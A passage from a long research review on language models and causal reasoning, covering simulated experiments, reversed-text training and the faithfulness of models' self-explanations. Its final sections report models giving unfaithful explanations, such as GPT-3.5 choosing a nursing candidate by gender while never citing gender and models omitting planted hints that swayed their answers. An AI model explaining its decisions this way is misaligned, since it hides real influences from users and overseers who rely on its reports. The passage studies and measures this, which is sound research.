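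| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models matched individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their error on effects was twice as large. A model can therefore give realistic answers for individual people and still get the effect of a message badly wrong. The comparison doesn't show that a regression could have forecast the experiment, because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to each treatment group's own data. This gave the regressions access to treated people's answers, which the language models didn't have.

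Noise in the experiment doesn't fully explain the models' larger error. Each country had about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each measured effect has a standard error of about 4 points, which could account for most of the regressions' error but not for the models'.

When Li and Ji showed the models the answers of six similar participants, the fit to individuals improved, but the error on effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that made the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of duty reduced that error in eight of the nine, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Choosing between these prompts by their fit to individuals would have selected the one with larger errors on effects.

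The models did worst on the tree-planting task. In the human data, belief in climate change hardly correlated with planting trees (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly extrapolate from attitudes to behaviour, so if a message raises belief, the models also predict more trees.

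This resembles recommending mouthwash to prevent cancer, except that here most of the correlation is absent from the real data. A model that had compressed those data would have reproduced the 0.11. The small models seem to have learned the common story that people act on what they believe. But that story can't be the main reason for their errors, since the prompt that exaggerated the correlation most also gave the best estimates of effects. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes didn't reliably help. Its error on tree-planting fell by two points for one intervention, stayed about the same for another and rose by eight for a third.

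### When the treatment changes who answers

Changing one detail of a prompt can shift other details that were meant to stay constant, and in simulated experiments a stronger model may not fix this. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, consider a test of two health coaches, one technical and one more general. The prompt describes the simulated user only as a 30-year-old man, so the model has to fill in the rest. A technical conversation about exercise suggests a serious athlete, and the model may start to answer as one.

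Suppose that 30% of such men are athletes, and that 90% of athletes and 50% of the others would be satisfied with either coach. In a real trial, each coach would satisfy 62% of the men. Now suppose the model simulates an athlete 60% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the general one. The technical coach then satisfies 74% of the simulated men and the general coach 58%, so the technical coach appears to raise satisfaction by 16 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

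Write a for the treatment, L for the stated profile, x for the traits that the profile leaves out and y for the outcome. In a real trial, where chance decides who gets which treatment, and in a simulation, the probability of y is respectively

Σₓ P(y | a, x, L) P(x | L)

Σₓ P(y | a, x, L) P(x | a, L)

As in the smoker's breath example, the two lines differ only in their weights. The model uses the intervention as evidence about the person, so a simulated experiment is confounded in the same way as an observational study of people who chose their own coach.

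The researchers checked for the problem by asking simulated people about things that no treatment could change, such as their race. They tested six models in a survey where a leading statement came before the question, and in conversations where an assistant praised or disparaged a book or film. In the survey, answers to these background questions differed between treatments for most models. Adding details closely related to the topic usually reduced the difference, and the estimated effects also changed before stabilizing. Adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the problem worse.

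In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models showed hardly any shift. The researchers had expected this, because a model that is better at inferring unstated facts will infer more of them from the treatment. They didn't compare the simulated effects with real ones, so it isn't known how much the shift reduces accuracy.

A model that forecasts a trial's results directly doesn't have to imagine a person, and the trial plan specifies random assignment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that telling simulated respondents about the design restored plausible demand curves in one simulated market. But doing so may also change the psychology that the simulation is supposed to capture, since real participants usually don't know what the experimenter is varying.

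### Vaccination in Sweden and Ghana

Most of these experiments measured what people said, but *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination and checked official records to see who got vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. In rural Ghana, a low cash incentive raised it by 13.3 points and a high one by 11.2, but only the low incentive's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

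The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the open models, training some versions further on other vaccination studies, some on a pilot consisting of a fifth of the trial, and some on both in turn. Each model was given a participant's profile and treatment and estimated the probability that the participant would get vaccinated.

| Source of the forecast | Typical error on effects, Sweden (points) | Typical error on effects, Ghana (points) |
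|---|---|---|
| Open models as released | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open models trained on other studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Open models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Open models trained on other studies, then the pilot | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect at all | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error that chance would plausibly produce | 3.5 | 14.3 |

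Without the pilot, most of the open models clearly failed. The four trained on other studies estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Those studies gave them little basis for a better estimate, because they included only two cash incentives for which behaviour was recorded, and a labelling mistake made one of these appear to reduce vaccination by 14 points.

Training on the pilot brought most of the predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted effects reproduced peculiarities of the pilot data. In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot predicted that the payment would have an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, close to the pilot's estimate of 2.6 and well short of 4.7. In Ghana, where people in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, the models had mainly learned which pilot villages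 vaccinated. The village's name explained 96% to 99% of the variation in their predictions, and what they had learned was of little use for predicting vaccination in other villages.

How accurately a model predicted individuals' behavior did not indicate how accurately it predicted effects. In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot reduced the squared error on individual predictions by 15% to 17%, and a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did equally well. Missing an effect barely increases this error. If a payment raises the vaccination rate from 75% to 80% and a model predicts 75% for everyone, missing the effect adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its average squared error among those paid. The other 0.16 comes from not knowing which of them will get vaccinated.

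The bottom row of the table shows a limit on what we can learn from the two trials. Because the Swedish trial estimates the effects imprecisely, a model that knew the true effects exactly could still have had a measured error of up to 3.5 points. A forecast of no effect had an error of 2.3 points. The trials therefore could not separate the pilot-trained models from that forecast, and they could not have shown that a better model was more accurate. Batistoni and colleagues make a stronger argument by comparing the models with ordinary regressions fitted to the same training data, which could learn whatever the models had learned from it. Across 72 comparisons covering effects, rates and individuals, the fine-tuned model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times.

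The untuned models had two apparent successes. GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect in the Swedish trial at 4.2 points, and Qwen3 32B came within 3 points of the true effect of the low cash incentive in Ghana. But 4.2 is exactly the figure in the published Swedish paper, and both models finished training after the trials were published, so they may have recalled the results instead of predicting them. Testing models on new experiments avoids this problem.

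### Do the models know the correlations?

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can say how often things occur together in real populations, and the models did poorly overall. The test used ten large datasets about the United States, covering topics such as income, diabetes, drug use, degrees and arrests. One question was how the share of people who have used marijuana varies with age. If a language model were a compressed record of which things occur together, it should at least be good at answering such questions.

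In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) similarly found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Like the simulated tree-planters, these respondents resemble stereotypes more than summaries of data.

Plečko and colleagues conclude that models must also have limited knowledge of interventions. They rely on the causal hierarchy theorem and add that causal assumptions without the right observed frequencies don't determine the effects of interventions either. This is true for anyone calculating an effect from frequencies and a graph, but a model can also learn the effect from a trial report. Someone may know that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by a fifth without knowing how common strokes are. They couldn't say how many strokes the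 drug would prevent in a town, but they would be right about the relative reduction in risk. So a lack of observational knowledge makes some interventional answers unreliable, but not necessarily all of them.

One of the benchmark's two methods may also understate what models have learned. It poses a question about one person, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", or its answers over many repetitions, with the share in the population. A model that had learned that the true share was a quarter might still answer "no" every time, because "no" is the more likely answer for any one person.

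Even with that allowance, these results are hard to explain if the models only compress correlations, because the models often lacked the relevant correlations.

### Why the results disagree

The main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Method | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Simulated respondents | Survey answers | Good ranking, effects doubled |
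| Vivalt | Six models, up to GPT-6 Astra | Direct forecast | Many economic outcomes | Best model's squared error about half that of predicting zero |
| Li and Ji | Three small models | Simulated respondents | Attitudes and a tree-planting task | Realistic answers, large errors on effects |
| Batistoni and colleagues | GPT-4o and four open models | Simulated participants | Recorded vaccinations | After pilot training, not separable from predicting no effect |

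Model strength explains part of the difference. On identical questions, GPT-5.1 did clearly worse than the five other models in Vivalt's comparison, and in the drug trials skill grew with model scale. But strength doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4 is older and weaker than most of these models and still ranked survey effects well. Its task was easier because the treatments were texts, the outcomes were answers given soon after reading them, and the score didn't penalize errors in the overall size of the effects.

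The type of outcome also matters. In the climate experiment, the same small models and the regressions all made their largest errors on the tree-planting task, so behaviour there was harder to predict. Models can still predict some behaviour, since Vivalt's questions include outcomes such as purchases. A model that reads a plan for a pricing experiment can draw on the results of earlier pricing experiments, whereas a model playing one customer has to produce a decision, and the effect has to be calculated from many such decisions.

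That makes the method a likely cause of the disagreement, but none of these studies tested one strong model with both methods on the same new experiments. Having GPT-6 Astra forecast Vivalt's 862 effects directly and also simulate the participants would show how much the method affects accuracy. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that simulation would be less accurate, and perhaps that it would improve more slowly as models get stronger.

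The third prediction was that a model that only compresses correlations would reproduce outcomes better than effects. Small models that simulate people behave roughly this way, and so do models fine-tuned on a pilot. The prediction fails for the strongest models when they are asked directly. On experiments whose results it almost certainly hadn't seen, GPT-6 Astra had about half the squared error of a forecast of no effect. Vivalt didn't include a forecaster that used only correlations, and such a forecaster might also beat a forecast of no effect, because correlations often have the same sign as effects. It would be surprising if it matched the sizes of effects this well, though, because confounding usually distorts the sizes of correlations. In the drug trials, predictions also changed when only the drug changed.

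### A forecast and the reason given for it

A correct forecast doesn't show that the model's stated reason produced it. Vivalt's models gave explanations with their numbers, which were used only to check that each forecast was in the right units.

Suppose a model predicts that text-message reminders will raise savings by 0.05 standard deviations, and explains that people forget to save. The prediction could be right even if the explanation is wrong, because the model may have relied on earlier trials of reminders that found effects of about that size. To test the explanation, we could rewrite the study plan so that forgetting can't matter, for example by having the bank move the money automatically for everyone in both groups, and ask for a new forecast in a fresh context. If the first forecast depended on forgetting, the new one should be close to zero. The drug swap is a different test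 because it replaces the treatment, and a model could respond correctly to a drug's name and still be wrong about how the drug works.

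## Results from models trained on reversed text

All the tests so far concern worlds in which causes come before effects, so none of them addresses the fourth prediction, that causal claims fail where there is no entropy gradient. The closest research on language models compares a model trained to predict the next word with one trained on reversed text to predict the previous word.

### Equal information in both directions

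The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items already read. This chain rule holds whether we start from the beginning or the end, so describing smoking and cancer took 1.197 bits per person in either order.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate the rule with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9. Suppose the text is 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forwards, each factor has a probability of 1/9 and the answer is then certain:

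1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/81

Reading backwards, 12 of the 81 products end in 2, and 4 of those 12 have a 1 before it. The second factor is then equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 6, and it settles the first:

12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81

The uncertainty falls in different places, but the total is the same. An ideal learner would therefore predict text equally well in both directions.

### A small advantage for reading forwards

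Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on web text. The two models in a pair had the same design, settings, and training passages, but one processed each passage from the last token (a word or word fragment) to the first. In the main experiment, the models had 405 million parameters and were trained on about 27 billion tokens, in passages of 256 tokens.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

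| | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference in loss | Forward perplexity | Backward perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% | 16.2 | 17.5 |

The gap is small but consistent. Forward models did better than backward models in all eight languages of the main comparison and in three more added later. In Greek, the gap across four repetitions was 2.46% ± 0.18. The gap grew with the length of the passages and the size of the model. In English, the smallest model, with 5 million parameters, did slightly better backwards.

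Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran a similar test on people in 1951. They found guessing the previous letter of a text much harder than guessing the next one, but scored only slightly worse.

### Why one direction is harder

Real networks, unlike an ideal learner, have limited computing power. To show how this matters, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on strings that gave two prime numbers below 100,000, followed by their product. A forward model has to multiply, while a backward model has to factor the product, which is believed to be very hard for large numbers. A perfect model would have a total loss of 17.6 per string in either direction. The forward model's loss was 22.2, and the backward model's was about 30. The backward model extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product.

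Their explanation for ordinary language relies on sparsity, meaning that each item depends on only a few others. Suppose there are ten switches and ten lights. The first light shows the position of the first switch. Each later light is on when its own switch and the one before it are in different positions. Each light therefore depends on at most two switches, but working out the tenth switch's position requires all ten lights. Networks learn sparse rules more easily, and reversing a sparse rule usually gives a less sparse one. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a controlled task in which networks took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long to learn one direction of a mapping as the other.

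This doesn't explain why the forward direction is easier. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people learn and teach language in the order they hear it, so languages evolve to be simple in that order. They support this only with a small artificial example.

Causation might also contribute to the gap, since texts often move from causes to effects, and effects may be easier to compute from causes than causes from effects. But the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English, and speakers of both languages live in the same world, with the same entropy gradient. Physics can't explain that difference, so at least part of the gap must come from the languages or the texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues list a link with thermodynamics as an open question.

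### Neuroscience papers in reverse

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on twenty years of neuroscience publications, either as written or with all the characters in reverse order. They then tested the models on BrainBench, which pairs each of 200 published abstracts with a version in which neuroscientists had changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases". They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

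The backward models had higher perplexity on these abstracts, but they chose correctly slightly more often than the forward models, a difference well within chance (p = 0.24). Higher perplexity need not reduce accuracy, because the choice depends only on which of the two versions has the lower perplexity. If reading backwards raises the perplexities from 12 and 13 to 14 and 15, the choice stays the same. The largest models of both kinds outscored human experts. The models didn't need to read words in their normal order to learn whatever they had learned about how experiments turn out.

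In the 2024 comparison, the forward and backward models divided the text into different tokens, and the researchers left out the marker that lets a model assign a probability to the first token. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, corrected both problems and trained 27 new models. Forward models again had slightly lower perplexity, by a margin that grew with model size, and accuracy on BrainBench again didn't differ detectably. In the 2024 study, the backward models had also agreed less with human experts about which abstracts were difficult, but this difference disappeared in the new models.

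Some of the new models read each passage in a fixed shuffled order. The chain rule applies to them too, yet their perplexity was far higher. The researchers traced this to the networks' attention, which is biased toward certain positions, such as nearby tokens. So the order of prediction can greatly affect perplexity for reasons unrelated to time.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger backward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens. These models also ended with a higher loss than matching forward models. The smaller one did slightly better than its forward match on two question-answering tests, but the larger one did worse on all nine tests. It scored 62% against the forward model's 67% at choosing sensible continuations of a text, 39% against 57% on trivia, and 1% against 13% on programming.

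According to Yin and colleagues, the loss is higher on reversed text because the words before a given word are, on average, more informative about it than the words after it. This can't be true of the text itself, because the chain rule makes the two averages equal over a whole passage. It may be true of the information a network of limited size can extract.

### Is the training objective blind to direction?

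Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that next-word training is blind to the direction of text, although language itself is not. His measure of the direction in language is the *time-reversal divergence*. For a very long sequence of n tokens, it is

A = (1/n) × average of log₂ [P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) / P(xₙ, …, x₂, x₁)]

The measure A compares the probability of a sequence with that of the same sequence in reverse. If the two are equal for every sequence, A is zero and nobody could tell which way the text runs.

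Take a faulty traffic light that should go from green to yellow to red and back to green. At each change it moves to the correct next colour with probability 0.9 and to the previous colour with probability 0.1. A perfect model of the log has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits per change, whether it reads the log forwards or backwards. But the time-reversal divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits per change

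Ten changes therefore provide about 25 bits of evidence about the log's direction, which is nearly always enough to be sure of it. If the light were equally likely to move either way, the divergence would be zero.

Sahasrabudhe concludes that models may fail to capture this asymmetry because training optimises a quantity that ignores it. This doesn't follow, because the log and its reversal have the same lowest possible loss but different models achieve it. A model that reaches that loss on the forward log has learned that yellow follows green nine times out of ten, so it has learned the direction completely.

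He also predicts that forward and backward training will have indistinguishable learning curves, which conflicts with the measured gaps. His proof reverses both the text and which tokens the network can see, so the network still predicts each word from the words that precede it in the original text. The proof therefore doesn't show that predicting words from the words after them is equally easy.

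### Reversing whole sentences

Sagawa (2026, *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*) computes a similar ratio for individual texts from a language model's own probabilities and calls the result entropy production. With GPT-2, when the order of the tokens was reversed, the result mostly reflected broken grammar, since "book a is This" is improbable whatever it describes. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of the sentences while keeping each one intact.

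The test texts had four sentences each. In the causal texts, each event led to the next, as when a glass slips from a hand, falls and breaks. The others listed unrelated facts about one thing, such as a library. Five language models each wrote 100 texts of both kinds. Entropy production tended to be higher for the causal texts. The difference was clear in three of the five sets with GPT-2 and in all five with the larger Qwen3-4B. In those three GPT-2 sets, a randomly chosen causal text had higher entropy production than a randomly chosen non-causal one about 63% to 73% of the time.

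Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, reproduced this result and found it in new texts whose causal graphs he had fixed in advance. He compared all 24 orders of each text's sentences and attributed 71% to 93% of the written order's advantage in Sagawa's texts to causal order. Without a space that Sagawa had added at the start of each text, the share fell to 10% to 19%. Many models encode a word differently at the start of a text, so moving the first sentence without the added space produces sequences that the model would never normally receive. When Taguchi re-encoded each text after rearranging it, still without the space, most of the effect came back, so the difference between causal and non-causal texts seems real.

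Calling Sagawa's measure entropy production is harder to justify. Taguchi also tested models that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order, comparing the probability each text gets when filled in left to right with the probability it gets right to left. This comparison would give zero for every text if the model were perfectly consistent, just as physical entropy production is zero for a reversible process. Sagawa's measure has no such zero for an individual text. However, Taguchi's comparison barely distinguished causal texts from the others, while Sagawa's measure did so clearly in two of the same models.

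Neither researcher tested texts in which events follow a known order without causing one another, such as a monarch's birthdays. The measure may therefore respond to any natural order of events, not specifically to causation.

### The order of words and the order of events

Reversing a text changes the order of its words but not the order of the events it describes. Even ordinary text can state an effect before its cause, as in "The glass broke because it fell." When Yin and colleagues gave their backward model a closing sentence in which Mike leaves his job to start a business, it wrote the earlier part of the story, in which Mike had a good job but didn't want to do it for the rest of his life. The model produced the words from last to first, but Mike's reason still comes before his decision in the story.

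All the training text also comes from a world of rising entropy. A newspaper read from the last word to the first still reports that eggs break and fires leave ash. A backward model that learned perfectly from such text would encode the same facts about eggs as a forward model. No one could collect text from a world without an entropy gradient, because writing is a record, and records depend on the gradient.

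The fourth prediction is therefore untested. The forward advantage doesn't support it, and the backward models' success on BrainBench doesn't count against it.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would train models on records of a simulated world whose basic rule is reversible, using some runs that start at low entropy and others that don't. Ebtekar describes suitable worlds, which are grids of cells related to the causal multibaker maps.

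Two studies partly address this question, though neither tested causal claims. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) trained a small attention model on simulated motion. The model's predictions became as irreversible as the data, and making two of its sets of weights equal removed the irreversibility. *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (2026) trained a neural network to identify the direction of time in recordings of a quantum system. The system evolves reversibly when undisturbed, and the direction came from the randomness that measurements introduced.

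Researchers could use Albert's procedure for the walk on the beach to find the right answers. For worlds without a low-entropy start, they would skip the step that discards histories that lack one.

| World | Order of the records | What a change in the middle should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy start | First moment to last | What comes later in the text |
| Low-entropy start | Last moment to first | What comes earlier in the text |
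| No entropy gradient | Either | Both sides equally |

The entries for a low-entropy start assume that past events left records. The box of 100 coins illustrates the bottom row. If the box has been running for a very long time, changing the present count from 70 heads to 80 raises the expected count by about 8 both ten seconds later and ten seconds earlier.

The models would have to be trained from scratch, since human text already contains the idea that causes come first. Researchers could train them to answer questions about changes using only worlds with a low-entropy start, with the records in both orders, so that the models would have to infer the direction of influence from the records themselves. The test would use new worlds with no entropy gradient. If a model's answers still implied that influence ran one way, it would be making the error that the fourth prediction describes. It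 would also help to vary the randomness of the hidden details separately from the entropy of the start, because physicists and philosophers disagree about which matters more.

A quicker check would be to describe Rovelli's two colliding stones to a current chatbot and ask whether the collision affected the velocities before it or only those after it. But Rovelli's paper may be in the chatbot's training data, so a correct answer would be weak evidence.

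## When the explanation is about the model itself

The tests so far covered models' causal claims about things outside the models, such as patients, warehouses and voters. A model's explanation of its own answer is easier to check, because a tester can rerun the same model with one factor in the prompt changed. The tester controls the whole prompt, so no confounder can link that factor to the answer. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only whether the model's answer changes.

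In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. The model chose B in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations cited traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose B, now a man, only 30% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

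Researchers call a self-explanation faithful if it names the factors that really influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues measure a factor's influence by how far changing it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers y:

Σ P(y | changed prompt) log₂ [P(y | changed prompt) / P(y | original prompt)]

For the nurses, this gives 0.70 log₂(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.61 bits; zero would mean gender made no difference. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the factors in a question, between each factor's influence and how often the explanations cite it.

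### From planted cues to prediction

In the best-known early result, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to nudge models towards a particular answer. The models' explanations could leave out the cue and justify the answer on other grounds. Chua and Evans repeated this kind of test on newer models in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). One of their cues was that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When such a cue changed the model's answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

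Planted cues become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue has nothing to confess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

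(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models tested, with scores from 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. With explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer, each model family's average score was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for self-explanations. For example, an explanation that heart disease becomes more common with age helps predict any well-informed model's answers. The self-explanations' advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points is small, but it appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models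 lack.

About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Asking for the change that would flip the answer

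A model can also explain an answer by stating what would have changed it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such statements and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to compare models of different sizes. Each model classified a text, tried to flip its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited text. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to judge whether a given statement followed from a short passage.

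| Model | Edits that flipped the answer, film reviews | Edits that flipped the answer, passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all ten models, each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. In another version, the model first listed the words behind its verdict and then edited only those. Its edits overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues say this version made the explanations less faithful. That is true of the three largest Qwen models, but averaged over all models and both tasks, the flip rate was 63%, compared with 62% for the plain prompt.

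A model doesn't need much self-knowledge to edit an input so that its answer flips. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a review changes almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed with only a general command of English. Predicting exactly where its own verdict would change is harder.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with small artificial datasets in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. One dataset contained all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model had to say whether each person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected its answers for every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer.

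When seven models were asked for any change that would flip the answer, their changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the *smallest* change that would flip the answer, the models usually changed too little to flip it. On the income questions, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

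The researchers read 30 examples of the reasoning that a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote during this task. The reasoning was about where some outside classifier would draw the line, not whether the model's own answer would change. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The models tested are now old, but the more capable ones had no clear advantage, so we can't assume that newer models no longer have this problem.

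### Training models to mention what changed their answer

Ordinary training provides little incentive for a model to learn how it would answer a different prompt. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added such an incentive in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, the question might say that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he did it to be helpful. If they insert "secretly", the model might answer that he wanted to take credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

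Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained in two ways. In one, the model learned from examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision. In the other, it wrote an explanation and earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that hadn't. Half the insertions had changed the decision, so always mentioning them would earn the reward only half the time.

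The score is the correlation between what changed the answer and what the model reported. For inserted words, training on yes/no answers raised this correlation from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But these models still didn't mention the influences when they explained their answers. Rewarding the explanations brought the score for mentions to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model mentions half the insertions, a correlation of 0.54 means it is right on 77% of them.

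For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports the same figures under both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. Two matches to three decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

The researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer before training began and didn't update these records as the model changed, so a model could earn a reward for mentioning a word that no longer affected it. Cheah and colleagues say that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old records. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to a different kind of insertion. Llama scored only 0.18 on hints after training on words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

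A model might also explain its own answers well by learning which words would sway most readers. To separate this from self-knowledge, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to describe how removing part of a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. It found evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, even though Llama was the weaker explainer overall.

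### Random answers and trivial edits

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests like these are unsuitable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. If so, a change in the answer after an edit may be weak evidence about the factor the researcher meant to test.

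Repeated runs average out much of the randomness. In the nurse example, swapping the genders lowered the preference for candidate B by 44 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, chance could plausibly produce a difference of about 12 points. Mayne and colleagues also calculated the best score a predictor could get if it always knew the model's most likely answer. This limit was 78% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 35%. Randomness in the models' answers therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's.

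Another idea is to rerun the model with the same random numbers, since, as Beckers points out, a computer generates them with a deterministic procedure. But the result can depend on irrelevant details of the program. For example, if the random number is 0.72, a program that picks candidate B whenever the number is below B's probability picks B before the swap (0.72 is below 0.74) and A after it (0.72 is above 0.30). Another program picks A whenever the number is below A's probability, which is 0.26 before the swap and 0.70 after it, so it picks B both times. The two programs give every answer the same probability, but swapping the gender changes the answer on this run only in the first program. Testing claims about probabilities is therefore safer than testing claims about a single run.

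Kalyvas and colleagues set the model to always choose the most likely next token, which makes each answer repeatable, but the answer could still depend on a detail as small as a comma. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with 50 wordings of the income question. Of the proposed changes that had failed to flip its answer, 91.4% also failed under all 50 wordings.

Measuring changes in probability also helps, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposes. If an edit raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, the model's top answer changes even though the edit has little effect. A rise from 1% to 49% is a far larger effect, but the top answer stays the same.

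A comma that changes a model's answer is a real influence, but no readable explanation could list every such influence. It is therefore fairer to judge an explanation by each factor's average effect over many wordings. By that standard, sensitivity to punctuation limits how well any explanation can predict a model's answers, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a factor as influential as gender was for the nurses.

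### Changing the network from inside

Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. One method, called an interchange intervention, copies some activations from one run into another.

Suppose we ask a model whether an item priced at $5 costs between $2 and $8. We might propose that the model separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, and answers yes if both are true. To test this, we run a second prompt and copy only the activations that we think hold the result of the upper-limit check. We then rerun the first prompt with those activations in place.

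| Second prompt | Above its lower limit? | Below its upper limit? | Its own answer | Expected answer to the first prompt after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7, between $1 and $3 | yes | no | no | no |
| $5, between $10 and $20 | no | yes | no | yes |

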